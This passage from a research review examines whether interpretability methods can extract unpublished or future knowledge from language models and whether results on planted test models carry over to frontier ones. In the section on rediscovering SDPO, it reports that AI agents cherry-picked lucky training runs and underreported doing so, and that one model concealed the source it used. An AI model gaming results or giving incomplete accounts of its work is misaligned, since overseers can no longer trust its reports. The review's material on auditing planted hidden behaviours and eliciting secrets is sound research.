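
Researchers can also ask the models directly. *IdeaScientist* (2026) gave five models the titles of ten later papers and found no reliable recall of their contents. But if a model knew one paper in ten, a random sample of ten would miss all the known ones 35% of the time. The paper concedes that the knowledge stored in a model can't be fully controlled.

### Language models that stop at a date

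A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting modern models did not make them write convincingly like people of the past. It describes training from scratch on period text as the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. Its model, trained on books from 1880 to 1914, produced text that was free of later ideas but much less fluent than real writing from the time.

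A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ask whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the computing machines Alan Turing described in 1936. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

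They haven't yet reported attempting any of these. They measured how surprising descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In another experiment, talkie learned to write very simple Python programs from examples in its prompt, although its training text predates digital computers. Its correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example, so if it failed to find relativity, that would be weak evidence that relativity could not be inferred from the physics of 1911.

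Even this model's training data includes some information from after its cutoff. An earlier version contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Scanned books can have wrong dates or modern introductions, and the software that transcribes them sometimes inserts modern facts. Modern introductions are a particular problem for tests of discovery, because an editor may point out which of the old ideas proved right.

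Average surprise, the usual test of a cutoff, can miss such leaks, as happened with talkie. It may also rise for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, measured surprise at histories that narrate events year by year. Surprise at later years also rose for a model whose training data included one of these histories.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a more specific check. Its developers trained Polish models on text from before 1918, using a list of modern terms to filter out later documents. They then tested one model on 14 modern words that were not on the list, including those for penicillin, radar and laser. The model needed 4.0 bits per byte to encode these words, about the same as for the words on the list and far more than the 0.9 it needed for words of the period. A tester could do the same with the vocabulary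 of the discovery being used.

Even with a perfect cutoff, the earlier literature contains hints of later discoveries. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent and had predicted that gravity bends light, so a model that proposed these ideas might only be repeating him. Finding what people had already written can be useful, but the tester should search the earlier texts for the model's answer before calling it a discovery.

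### Rediscovering a training method

A test by the research group Epoch AI shows how quickly a recent discovery stops being usable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as SDPO, which people had recently published. In SDPO, a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

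GPT-5.6 Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. At equal training time it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and picked lucky results. In its transcript, Fable 5 described doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up.

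Before the group finished its write-up, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO. It didn't name SDPO as its source, although it had searched the code it was given for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up. Familiarity with SDPO therefore raised one score but wasn't enough to solve the task.

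The test has a good scoring rule, because any method that improved training as much as SDPO would have counted, including one nobody had thought of. But it covers only one discovery. The agents also had to write code and run experiments, so their failure doesn't show that the idea was absent from what they had learned.

Testers can also use answers that aren't public. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes testing agents on questions from unpublished papers, so the answers could not have been in their training data. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead turn known discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms. That makes recall harder, but a capable model may still recognise the discovery.

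### Answers and internals

Most of these tests score a model's outputs, including BrainBench, which uses perplexity, a measure computed from next-token probabilities. They can show that a model has useful knowledge about findings made after its training cutoff, but not that anyone can extract that knowledge by examining the model's internals.

Only two tests of the second kind appear to exist. One is the work on thermoelectrics. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues, 2026) is the other, and it trained a transformer on patents, with a separate token for each code in the international classification of technologies. Inventors were more likely to later combine two technologies for the first time if the embeddings of their codes were similar, and some signals appeared decades ahead. As with the thermoelectrics, this predicts what people will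 try, which may differ from what works. No published test seems to have recovered a later discovery from the activations of a large language model.

The thermoelectrics study is also a borderline case. Word2vec itself uses *w* · *o* to predict neighbouring words, so apart from the division by length, the ranking is the network's own prediction of which materials appear near "thermoelectric".

Tshitoyan and colleagues came closer to knowledge extraction when they traced the words that linked a material to the prediction. For example, CsAgGa₂Se₄ ranked highly partly because of its association with "chalcogenide", a class of compounds that includes many good thermoelectrics. Chemists can assess that reason, but they already knew it, so the embeddings supplied new candidates without a new rule.

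*SciTBERT* (2026) makes a stricter test feasible by introducing 13 language models for scientific and technological text, one for each year from 2013 to 2025. Each was trained from scratch on text up to the end of its year. Its list of tokens also comes only from text up to that date, so a term coined later has no token of its own that could reveal it.

1. Choose open questions from reviews published before the cutoff, so that later success plays no part in the choice.
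2. Give one group of investigators the model's activations, and another only its outputs and the papers it trained on.
3. Collect each group's ranked findings before anyone looks up the answers.
4. Have specialists mark every finding as confirmed, refuted, untested or already known at the cutoff, and report the four numbers separately.

If the group with access to the activations found no more than the group that could only read the papers and ask the model, that access would have added nothing, though the model might well contain knowledge of later discoveries.

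## Testing for structure the investigators did not expect

Most investigators in planted tests had some idea of what to look for. Some checked whether a network contained a quantity they could name, such as the disc on an Othello square. Others chose from a known family of rules, such as decision trees over ten fields. Only a few had no list of candidates and had to describe what a network had learned without one, as a scientist hoping for a discovery would.

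### How many hypotheses each task leaves open

The three-digit example, where the answer is yes when the first two digits add up to 10 or more, shows how different these tasks are. If each wrong rule matches the network's answer on half of all records, about *N* × 2⁻ⁿ of *N* wrong rules will match it on all *n* randomly chosen records, as in the earlier example with ten yes-or-no fields.

An investigator who checks one named rule has only that rule to test, and if it is wrong, it has a 3% chance of matching all five records in a sample of five. Suppose instead that she knows only that the rule adds two of the three digits and compares the sum with a threshold from 1 to 18. There are 3 × 18 = 54 such rules, and after 11 records an average of only 0.03 wrong ones still match.

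With no restriction, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign yes or no to the 1,000 records. However many records she has seen, the assignments that fit them split evenly on every other record, so she learns nothing about the rest and has to work from a shorter list. Testing a list of a million rules would take only 25 records, though real alternatives are harder to exclude because similar rules agree on most records. Testing a long list is therefore easier than making sure the true rule is on it. A method that passes a check has confirmed an idea that somebody else supplied, which is little evidence that it could have supplied the idea itself.

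A long list of hypotheses also needs a stricter standard of proof, because more wrong ones will pass a test by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines a method for generating many hypotheses with a procedure for testing many.

The table sorts some of the main planted results by task.

| Task | Planted structure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check a named quantity | Othello board | Probes got 99.6% of squares right |
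| Check a named quantity | Parse trees of a grammar | Probes got 93% to 100% of symbols right |
| Check a named quantity | Terms of physical equations | Probes beat null networks for 16 of 25 quantities |
| Choose from a known family | Random decision trees | 79.7% accuracy with the best white-box tool, 75.0% without it |
| Choose from a known family | Order of eight states on a ring | The true order fitted best out of 2,520 |
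| Describe with no list | Casper's image rule | Nearly recovered, with a published hint |
| Describe with no list | Casper's number rule | Not recovered, though the solvers explained the mechanism |
| Describe with no list | 14 hidden behaviours in language models | Found in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best black-box tool |

Even the successful checks often depended on somebody first finding the right description of what the network represented. Othello networks represent discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent rather than as black or white, networks trained on orbits can encode ellipses instead of forces, and one network turned out to use trigonometry for modular addition.

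### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, so they are an obvious tool for describing a network without a list of concepts to look for. They have done badly in many planted tests, but Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the best-known negative results come from tasks that don't suit SAEs. Those tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model towards it, require somebody to name the concept first, and simple methods do both well. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are much better at finding concepts that nobody has named.

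They argue that an SAE's features can't contain more information than the activations they come from, so a probe on the features has no natural advantage over a probe on the activations. But the features also form a list of fairly precise concepts, short enough to search. Once researchers have used a feature to identify a concept, they can label data for it directly and no longer need the SAE. A feature that misses some cases can therefore still lead to a correct hypothesis.

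In one example, a language model added 36 and 59. Researchers found features for a final digit of 5 and for adding roughly 40 to roughly 50, which together give 95. Someone who had looked only for a carry digit would have missed these features.

Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that the researcher could not have said beforehand which concept answers the question. The concept itself may be familiar. A researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that headlines mentioning it get more clicks. Finding such a link is a weaker kind of discovery than finding the alien concepts Olah expected in networks that surpass people.

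Much of the negative evidence comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained probes on the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they used validation data to select the best of five ordinary kinds of probe, then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the options. They selected an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than when they chose from ordinary probes alone. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

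Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAE features to look for labelling errors and misleading correlations in data sets, which is closer to discovery. The features seemed promising at first, but simple baselines achieved similar results, so the distinction between known and unknown concepts does not explain all of the study's results.

### Generating hypotheses

The main positive evidence comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), by the same five researchers who wrote *Position*. They looked for concepts in a text that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. They trained an SAE on embeddings of the texts, selected the features that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe each feature.

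A description may predict less well than the feature it describes, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let the outcome lie between 0 and 1, and let *S* be the difference in its average between texts with and without a feature or concept. Then

*S*(description) ≥ *S*(feature) − *δ*,

where

*δ* = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(concept absent), P(feature inactive)).

Suppose a feature has an *S* of 0.20, its description has precision and recall of 0.9, and both the feature and the concept are absent from 95% of texts. Then *δ* is about 0.105, so the description's *S* is at least 0.095. If precision and recall are only 0.8, *δ* is 0.21, which is larger than the feature's *S*, so the formula gives no useful lower bound.

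In a planted test, they labelled texts positive if they belonged to any of five or fifteen topics, and each method had to name the topics. They paired descriptions with topics one to one, so no method could get credit twice for the same topic. A language model scored each pair 1 if the description and topic were the same, ½ if they were related and 0 if they were distinct. The table shows the judge's average score. The F1 in brackets measures how well the texts that fit each description matched the texts on the paired topic. BERTopic groups similar texts, NLParam describes the units of a network trained to predict the outcome, and HypoGeniC asks a language model to propose hypotheses from examples.

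| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Congressional bills, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.70 (0.58) | 0.61 (0.47) | 0.78 (0.67) |
| BERTopic | 0.48 (0.48) | 0.43 (0.40) | 0.88 (0.65) |
| NLParam | 0.30 (0.15) | 0.34 (0.16) | 0.50 (0.32) |
| HypoGeniC | 0.20 (0.15) | 0.39 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.25) |

The SAE method named two of the five Wikipedia topics exactly. Its descriptions of the other three were too narrow or too broad, such as highways in New York State when the topic was roads in the whole Northeast. Across three real data sets, 45 of its 60 hypotheses were statistically significant on new data, after a correction for testing 20 at a time. No other method had more than 24 significant hypotheses.

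This is good evidence that an SAE can suggest concepts nobody listed, but weaker evidence for knowledge extraction. The link between concept and outcome came from the labelled data, and the network that produced the embeddings supplied only the concepts. Researchers can use the same approach to compare language models. One hypothesis in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) was that Grok-4 asks users for more context than GPT-5 does, and the measured difference was 45.6 points.

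Newer methods have done better without SAEs. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes ExperiGen, an AI agent that proposes hypotheses and tests them by running code. It was the most accurate method in 9 of 10 comparisons with other methods, including the SAE method. Because it can write code, it can also test hypotheses about how a comment ranks within its thread, which no feature of a single comment can express.

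### Searching instead of training

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, ask whether trained tools such as SAEs find anything that a search through similar texts would miss. They gave an AI agent a database of 26 million activations, each stored with the text around it. To describe a new activation *a*, the agent retrieves the most similar ones, guesses what their texts have in common, and averages some of them into a direction *u* of length 1. It then removes that direction,

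*a*_new = *a* − (*u* · *a*) *u*,

and searches again. For an article about a song, it might find music first, then radio charts, then production credits.

The agent, an SAE and an activation oracle each named five concepts for passages from bills and Wikipedia. The agent covered the main concepts 1.6 to 1.9 times as well as the trained tools. It found the secret word of a Taboo model from a request for a hint 73% of the time, compared with 51% for the SAE and 80% for the oracle, counting closely related words as correct. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that trained tools do not yet extract much beyond what a search can recover.

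The results are not directly comparable with those of Movva and colleagues, because their SAEs were specific to each data set and this one was trained on general text. The agent also did badly on bills until the researchers added legal documents to its database. Anyone with the passages could have read them, so the test measures how well a method extracts information from activations. A search for similar texts is also unlikely to reveal a regularity that no text describes.

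SAEs may have trouble with such regularities too. In the artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues built, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. When some were much rarer than others, all four kinds of SAE recovered mainly the most common ones. Regularities that scientists have overlooked are more likely to be rare. Recovery also depends on how many active features researchers allow per input, and nobody knows the right number for a real network. In an experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the researchers allowed 50 instead of 20.

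Peng and colleagues are right that a poor probe can still be a useful source of ideas. The evidence that SAEs are an especially good source is weaker, because agents that search or run code have also beaten them at proposing unnamed concepts.

### Looking for shapes without labels

Researchers found the fractal of belief states in a small transformer by fitting a map to beliefs they already knew. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find such shapes without knowing the beliefs in advance. The method groups SAE features whose directions lie in the same low-dimensional space and fits a triangle, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, to each group. It then tests whether position inside the triangle predicts the next token better than any single feature does. If one feature does just as well, the group may be a set of separate detectors that happen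 to form a triangle.

The method recovered all five hidden processes from a transformer trained on them at once, with an *R*² between 0.31 and 0.89. But these figures come from the best of many settings, and choosing that setting required knowing the hidden processes.

Levinson then applied the method to Gemma-2-9B and found 13 candidate groups. Five passed the prediction test, while none of three groups built from random features did. With so few random groups, the difference could be due to chance. If passing were unrelated to a group's type, all five that passed would be candidates 29% of the time. One of the five seemed to track grammatical person, as in "I", "you" and "they". Pushing the activations towards its corners changed the text as expected with a score of 0.42, but a random group reached 0.36. The group with the most consistent advantage in prediction had no clear meaning. Levinson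 regards the results as preliminary, because ordinary text has no known variables to check them against.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for curved shapes, such as the ring formed by the days of the week. SAE features often cover one part of a shape each, so a feature for Monday and a feature for Thursday may point in different directions and never be active together. To find out which features belong together, the researchers fitted the model

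P(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it isn't, and *h*ᵢ adjusts for how common it is. *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for all the others. A strong value of either sign suggests that they belong to the same shape.

In a test with 48 planted shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, the method found groups that matched the planted ones without using any labels. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and one the researchers had not looked for, which seems to represent how imprecise a scientific measurement is. The researchers offer this interpretation as a hypothesis and call recovery of this kind "possible but unreliable".

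Both methods can find a variable that nobody named, but only if it is a triangle or a group of interacting features. This restriction makes the task easier than describing a network with no list, but it is still harder than choosing from a known family of rules.

### Building a test of discovery

A fair test has to measure whether investigators find the right ideas and also how many wrong ones they report along the way.

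1. The tester plants several structures of different kinds in one network, such as a hidden process, a grammatical rule and an arithmetic relation, and confirms that the network has learned each. The tester seals some of them, so that even the scorers don't know them.
2. The investigators receive the network and a limit on the number of findings, but no hint of what kind of structure it contains. A second group receives only the training data and the network's outputs. Some networks contain nothing planted.
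3. The scorers receive a key that mixes the unsealed structures with an equal number of decoys, which are plausible rules that the data don't follow. They don't know which are which.
4. The scorers compare each free-form description with the key and pair findings with entries one to one. They also apply each description to new cases on which similar rules would give different answers.
5. Findings that match nothing on the key go through checks fixed in advance. A finding passes if it predicts new data and fails to do so for a control network trained without the structure. If it claims that the network uses a quantity, it must also survive an intervention.
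6. The tester opens the sealed list and reports planted, unplanted and false findings separately.

The decoys measure how lenient the scoring is, because a description vague enough to fit almost anything will also match a decoy. The sealed structures show how scorers treat a true finding they did not expect. The scoring also needs a rule for duplicates, since 24% to 31% of the activation oracles' answers in Balasubramanian and Feizi's test repeated an earlier theme. For SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso handle duplicates by measuring the share of learned features that track distinct planted features.

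### A scoring example

Suppose the tester plants six structures and seals two. The key lists the other four along with four decoys, and the investigators report ten findings.

| Outcome | Findings |
|---|---|
| Same as a planted structure on the key | 2 |
| Related to a planted structure on the key | 1 |
| Repeats another finding | 1 |
| Matches a decoy | 1 |
| Passes the checks and matches a sealed structure | 1 |
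| Passes the checks but was never planted | 2 |
| Matches nothing and fails the checks | 2 |

With half a point for the related finding, the investigators recovered 3.5 of the six structures, or 58%. Excluding the repeat, three of the nine findings are false (the decoy and the two that failed), for a false discovery rate of 33%. If the scorers had rejected every finding that was not a planted structure on their key, the rate would have been 67%, and they would have thrown out a structure that the tester had planted. Because the key contained as many decoys as planted structures, the decoy match suggests that about one of the three matches to planted structures may also be luck.

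To judge how credible the two unplanted findings are, the tester can mix some false rules in with the findings and measure how often they pass the same checks. Suppose 10% of the false rules pass. If all four findings that matched neither the key nor the sealed list were false, at least two of them would pass about 5% of the time, so at least one of the two that passed is probably real. If 30% of the false rules pass, at least two of the four would pass about 35% of the time, and the tester should leave both findings unconfirmed.

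## Judging whether success carries over to frontier models

When a tool recovers the structure planted in a test model, readers tend to infer that it will also recover unknown structure from a frontier model. If it fails on a small, simple model, they tend to infer that it will fail on a large, complicated one.

Designers of planted tests often take a method's failure as evidence that it will also fail on harder cases. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle with their random rules are unlikely to solve harder problems. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see little hope that SAEs will work on real language models if they fail on activations built to suit them. Failing a planted test can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose that 4 out of 20 tools would work on a frontier model, and that all 4 pass the planted test, along with 8 of the other 16. Passing then raises a tool's chance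 of working on the frontier model only from 20% to 33%, while failing lowers it to zero.

But failure is conclusive only if the planted test is easier in every way that affects the tool. If one of the 4 good tools fails because the planted model is odd in some way, 1 in 9 rejected tools would have worked. Both inferences therefore depend on how planted models differ from natural ones, whose knowledge nobody planted.

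### Traces of the planted training

Most tests on language models plant a secret or a false fact by fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. The clearest evidence that this produces unusual models comes from model diffing, which here compares the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder and others gave both versions the same text and subtracted their activations:

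*d*ⱼ = average over texts of (*h*_planted(*j*) − *h*_original(*j*)),

where *j* is the position of a token in the text. They used only the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web passages. If the planted training had changed the model only on relevant topics, these differences would have revealed nothing about it.

They turned a difference into words by inserting it into a short prompt and recording which tokens the model then predicted. These included "culinary" for a model with false beliefs about baking, and "cat" and "kitty" for one that had come to favour cats after training only on sequences of numbers. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to what the training had instilled, depending on the model.

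The researchers gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to describe the training of 33 models. With five questions to each model, the agent identified the general topic for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

These scores probably reflect the models more than the method. The same analysis found little or nothing in models after ordinary chat training, which covers many topics. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every planted document has the same topic, so a constant signal for that topic lowers the training error. When they replaced this signal with the original model's activations, all three models they tested became worse at predicting the planted documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary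 text.

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, add two more reasons for caution. Narrow data leave most of a model's behaviour unconstrained, so that behaviour can drift in strange ways. They also suspect that what a model learns this way is fragile and carries over poorly to related tasks. But they point out that developers' own later training is also much narrower than the original training on web text, and a commenter on their post thinks this later training has all the same problems.

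That defence is weaker for knowledge extraction, because a frontier model's knowledge of proteins or planets presumably comes mostly from its original, broad training, which narrow fine-tuning imitates least well. Networks trained from scratch on Othello or orbits don't have this problem, but they are small and each has learned only one task.

### The same habit from different recipes

One remedy is to mix unrelated text in with the planted documents during training. Minder and colleagues found that adding one ordinary web page for every ten planted documents substantially reduced the traces, but also made the models believe the false facts less firmly. With equal amounts of each, their agent could no longer reliably name even the topic.

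In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much such choices matter. They trained 61 language models, each with about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless habits: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up, or mentioning submarines in any military context.

They used seven training methods. The first three used example conversations, synthetic documents, and pairs of answers in which training favours one over the other. The next three were the same methods with an equal amount of unrelated text added. The seventh repeated a stage of the developer's own training with some of the data altered, so the model acquired the habit along with everything else it learned at that stage.

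A model that shows its habit more often might be easier to read for that reason alone, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions showed a given habit about equally often when the topic came up. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the version made with the seventh method. On other topics, the habit appeared in 0.14% of replies on average. The researchers left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results because an investigator could guess the habit from some of their ordinary replies.

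They then tried to read the habits with activation oracles, the logit lens, its refinement, the Jacobian lens, and steering with activation differences. They also tried sparse autoencoders but got too little signal to include them in the main results. Even with the rates matched, the habits were much easier to read after some training methods than others. The ranking of the methods also changed with the habit, the tool and the base model. Repeating the training with the data in a different order changed the results little, so random variation probably doesn't explain these differences, although the researchers checked this only for the cake habit.

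With oracles and steering, models from the seventh method were always among the least readable or close to it. This method is also the closest to how a developer would train a real model.

Mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the habit clearly harder to read in two, clearly easier in two, and essentially no different in four. Minder and colleagues had tested mixing only on false facts that models learned from documents, which may be why their results looked more reliable.

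The researchers also used distillation to train 96 "students", each of which learned a habit only from the replies of another model that had it. The oracles led to the right habit 16.3% of the time for students of the trained models, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. The figure was 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned from pairs of answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data used to plant a habit are stylistically odd, which makes the habit easier to find. Students are not trained on those data, only on their teachers' ordinary replies.

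Nobody knows how readable a naturally acquired habit is in a frontier model, so the least readable test models aren't necessarily the most realistic. AuditBench had already shown that results depend on how a behaviour was planted. The new study confirms this at matched rates, so a score from one training method is only one of a wide range of possible scores. The study can't show where in that range a frontier model would fall. Its models are also tiny, and anyone could discover their habits with an ordinary request, such as asking for a cake recipe.

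### Frontier models without a reference

Model diffing, which requires a reference model, generally gave the best results in the study. With a reference model, the oracles' success on the Italian food habit differed greatly between versions, but without one they did about equally well on every version. Some of the variation between recipes may therefore reflect how strongly each recipe shifts the activations away from the original model's, which an investigator without the original could not measure.

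A tester who plants a habit always has the model from before it was planted. The developer of a frontier model also has earlier versions and can compare the model before and after chat training, but the difference includes everything that chat training changed. Minder and colleagues tried a similar comparison on models that had received both chat training and a planted false fact, and their agent found the fact about as easily as before. They take this as a sign that planted traces are artificially strong, since the trace of one narrow topic masked the changes from all of chat training.

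People outside the company often don't have the earlier versions. Even the developer has no useful reference for knowledge from the original training, because the only earlier model has random parameters and contains no knowledge. To get a reference, the developer would have to train a second model on the same data with the regularity in question removed. That would be extremely expensive, and nobody would know what to remove if the regularity is unknown.

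### When a failed test is misleading

A tool that fails on a planted model may still work on a natural one if the planted model is harder to read. Wang and colleagues found that training had damaged many of Pando's models, and they also checked whether such damage affects the tools. Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, they found that the logit lens revealed more about the habit in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). When they retrained 80 of Pando's models more gently, the logit lens improved most on those whose abilities recovered most.

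The logit lens's poor results on Pando may therefore be partly due to the damage. But the evidence is only correlational, and it is mixed. Wang and colleagues also planted biases in models that answer medical questions. A tool similar to the logit lens revealed more about a race bias in models that were better at medicine, but less about a gender bias in models that were better at conversation.

Testers can undo some of the damage by averaging the planted model's parameters with the original's:

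*W*_new = (1 − *q*) *W*_original + *q W*_planted.

A *q* of 0.8 keeps 80% of the change that the planted training made to each parameter, so a parameter that went from 2 to 3 is set to 2.8. In one of the medical models, lowering *q* to 0.8 moved the model's other abilities back towards the original's without reducing how often the planted bias appeared.

Planted models can be unusually hard to interpret for other reasons, such as the very small gradients of InterpBench's networks. Small models may also lack clear concepts, if Olah is right that concepts become clearer as networks approach human performance.

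Failure is more informative when the activations are artificial, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work, because faulty model training can't explain it. Their activations also satisfy the main assumption behind SAEs by design, yet none of the SAEs tested recovered the features perfectly. This result limits what people should expect of SAEs on language models but doesn't make them useless there.

### The same methods on planted and natural models

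The most direct test of either inference is to run the same methods on both kinds of model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that several known results about SAEs on language models also appear on their artificial activations. For example, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best although they reconstructed the activations poorly, and earlier tests on language models found the same pattern. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew these patterns, so matching them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The agreement also depends on the settings, since TopK SAEs did far better than Matryoshka SAEs when Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark.

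In another comparison, a general finding carried over but the ranking of SAE types did not. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that a relationship between two properties of SAE features, first seen on real activations, also held on planted ones. On planted activations, the relationship was strongest for JumpReLU SAEs, appearing in all 15 examples. On real activations, it was not statistically significant for JumpReLU.

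In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four circuit search methods on ten of InterpBench's planted tasks and on four tasks in ordinary language models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the circuits gave the same answer as the whole model, except for the task of comparing years, where it shows the percentage of correct answers. The planted column is an average over the ten tasks. The last row gives results for the planted circuit, or for the one that researchers had already worked out by hand.

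| Method | Planted tasks | Mary and John | Comparing years | Completing code descriptions | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients (EAP) | 86.7 | 90.5 | 95.8 | 27.9 | 84.3 |
| Gradients averaged over steps (EAP-IG) | 99.9 | 98.1 | 99.7 | 34.5 | 83.0 |
| Intervening on connections (ACDC) | 97.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 | 36.0 | 85.5 |
| Learning a mask (Edge-SP) | 98.2 | 85.6 | 99.8 | 37.2 | 33.1 |
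| Known circuit | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 34.0 | 87.7 |

EAP-IG had the highest score on every planted task but on only one of the four natural ones. Choosing it from the planted results would still have worked well, since it was never more than three points behind the best method. Choosing Edge-SP, which came second on the planted tasks, would have been much riskier, because it was the best method on two natural tasks and the worst on the other two. These scores measure behaviour, not whether a method found the right circuit. On the planted tasks, EAP-IG's circuits matched the model slightly more often than the planted circuits did.

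Geng and colleagues also tested whether faithfulness, the usual score for choosing between circuits, identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They defined the better circuit as the one that reproduced the model's answers more often on new inputs. Among the circuits that the four methods found, choosing by faithfulness gave the worse one in 8.7% of pairs on planted tasks and 18.0% on natural ones. The gap may be due to the particular circuits compared, since the error rates on the two kinds of task overlapped when the researchers made the rival circuits by swapping parts at random.

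The errors seem to have the same cause in both kinds of model. To isolate a circuit, an experimenter replaces the signals from the rest of the network, so the circuit receives inputs it would not normally get. Geng and colleagues selected 100 wrong choices and restored some of the original signals, which corrected 47 of 50 choices on planted tasks and 49 of 50 on natural ones. Findings from the planted models therefore carried over well for what goes wrong with the score, but less well for how often it happens.

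Results on secrets are mixed too. Having the model write the user's next message was the most successful method overall on planted secrets. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that on two Chinese models that withhold political facts, the same method produced less honest answers than simply asking. One model usually stopped writing too early, and the other wrote the user's message and then answered it with more censored text. An informal search with SAE features found little that wasn't already visible in the text.

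Two other black-box methods worked well on these models. One had the model continue plain text, and the other filled its prompt with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions. Both also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The researchers did not try any white-box methods, which use a model's internals, on the larger models because of their size. The results are therefore evidence of carry-over to frontier models only for black-box methods.

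### Structures found at more than one scale

The best evidence that success carries over comes from structures that researchers first understood in small networks and later found in larger ones. For example, researchers studying two-layer transformers identified a two-step copying mechanism that completes A B C A B with C. The second component of this mechanism is called an induction head. Olsson and others (2022) then looked for the mechanism in larger language models and concluded that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. Their evidence was causal in small networks but mostly correlational in large ones.

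Clock-face addition is the other case. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, which could add two numbers below 100 with an accuracy of 77% to 98%. The activations for a number *a* were close to

*h*(*a*) ≈ *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where *C* is a matrix fitted to the activations. Each value of *T* places the number on a circle that repeats every *T* steps. Together with the straight line for *a* itself, the circles form a kind of helix.

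To add 8 and 6, a model can add their angles on each circle. On the circle with *T* = 10, each step is 36°, so 8 is at 288° and 6 is at 216°. Their sum is 504°, or 144° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. On the circle with *T* = 100, each step is 3.6°, so the angles add to 50.4°, the position of 14.

The helix describes the activations well, and in GPT-J, one of the three models, it also captures most of their effect on the answer. The researchers changed one of the two numbers in a sum, then replaced its activations with the helix's values for the original number. This had 86% as much effect on the answer as copying in the original number's real activations. A general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions had 73% as much effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no meaningful effect, so the formula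 isn't flexible enough to fit any data.

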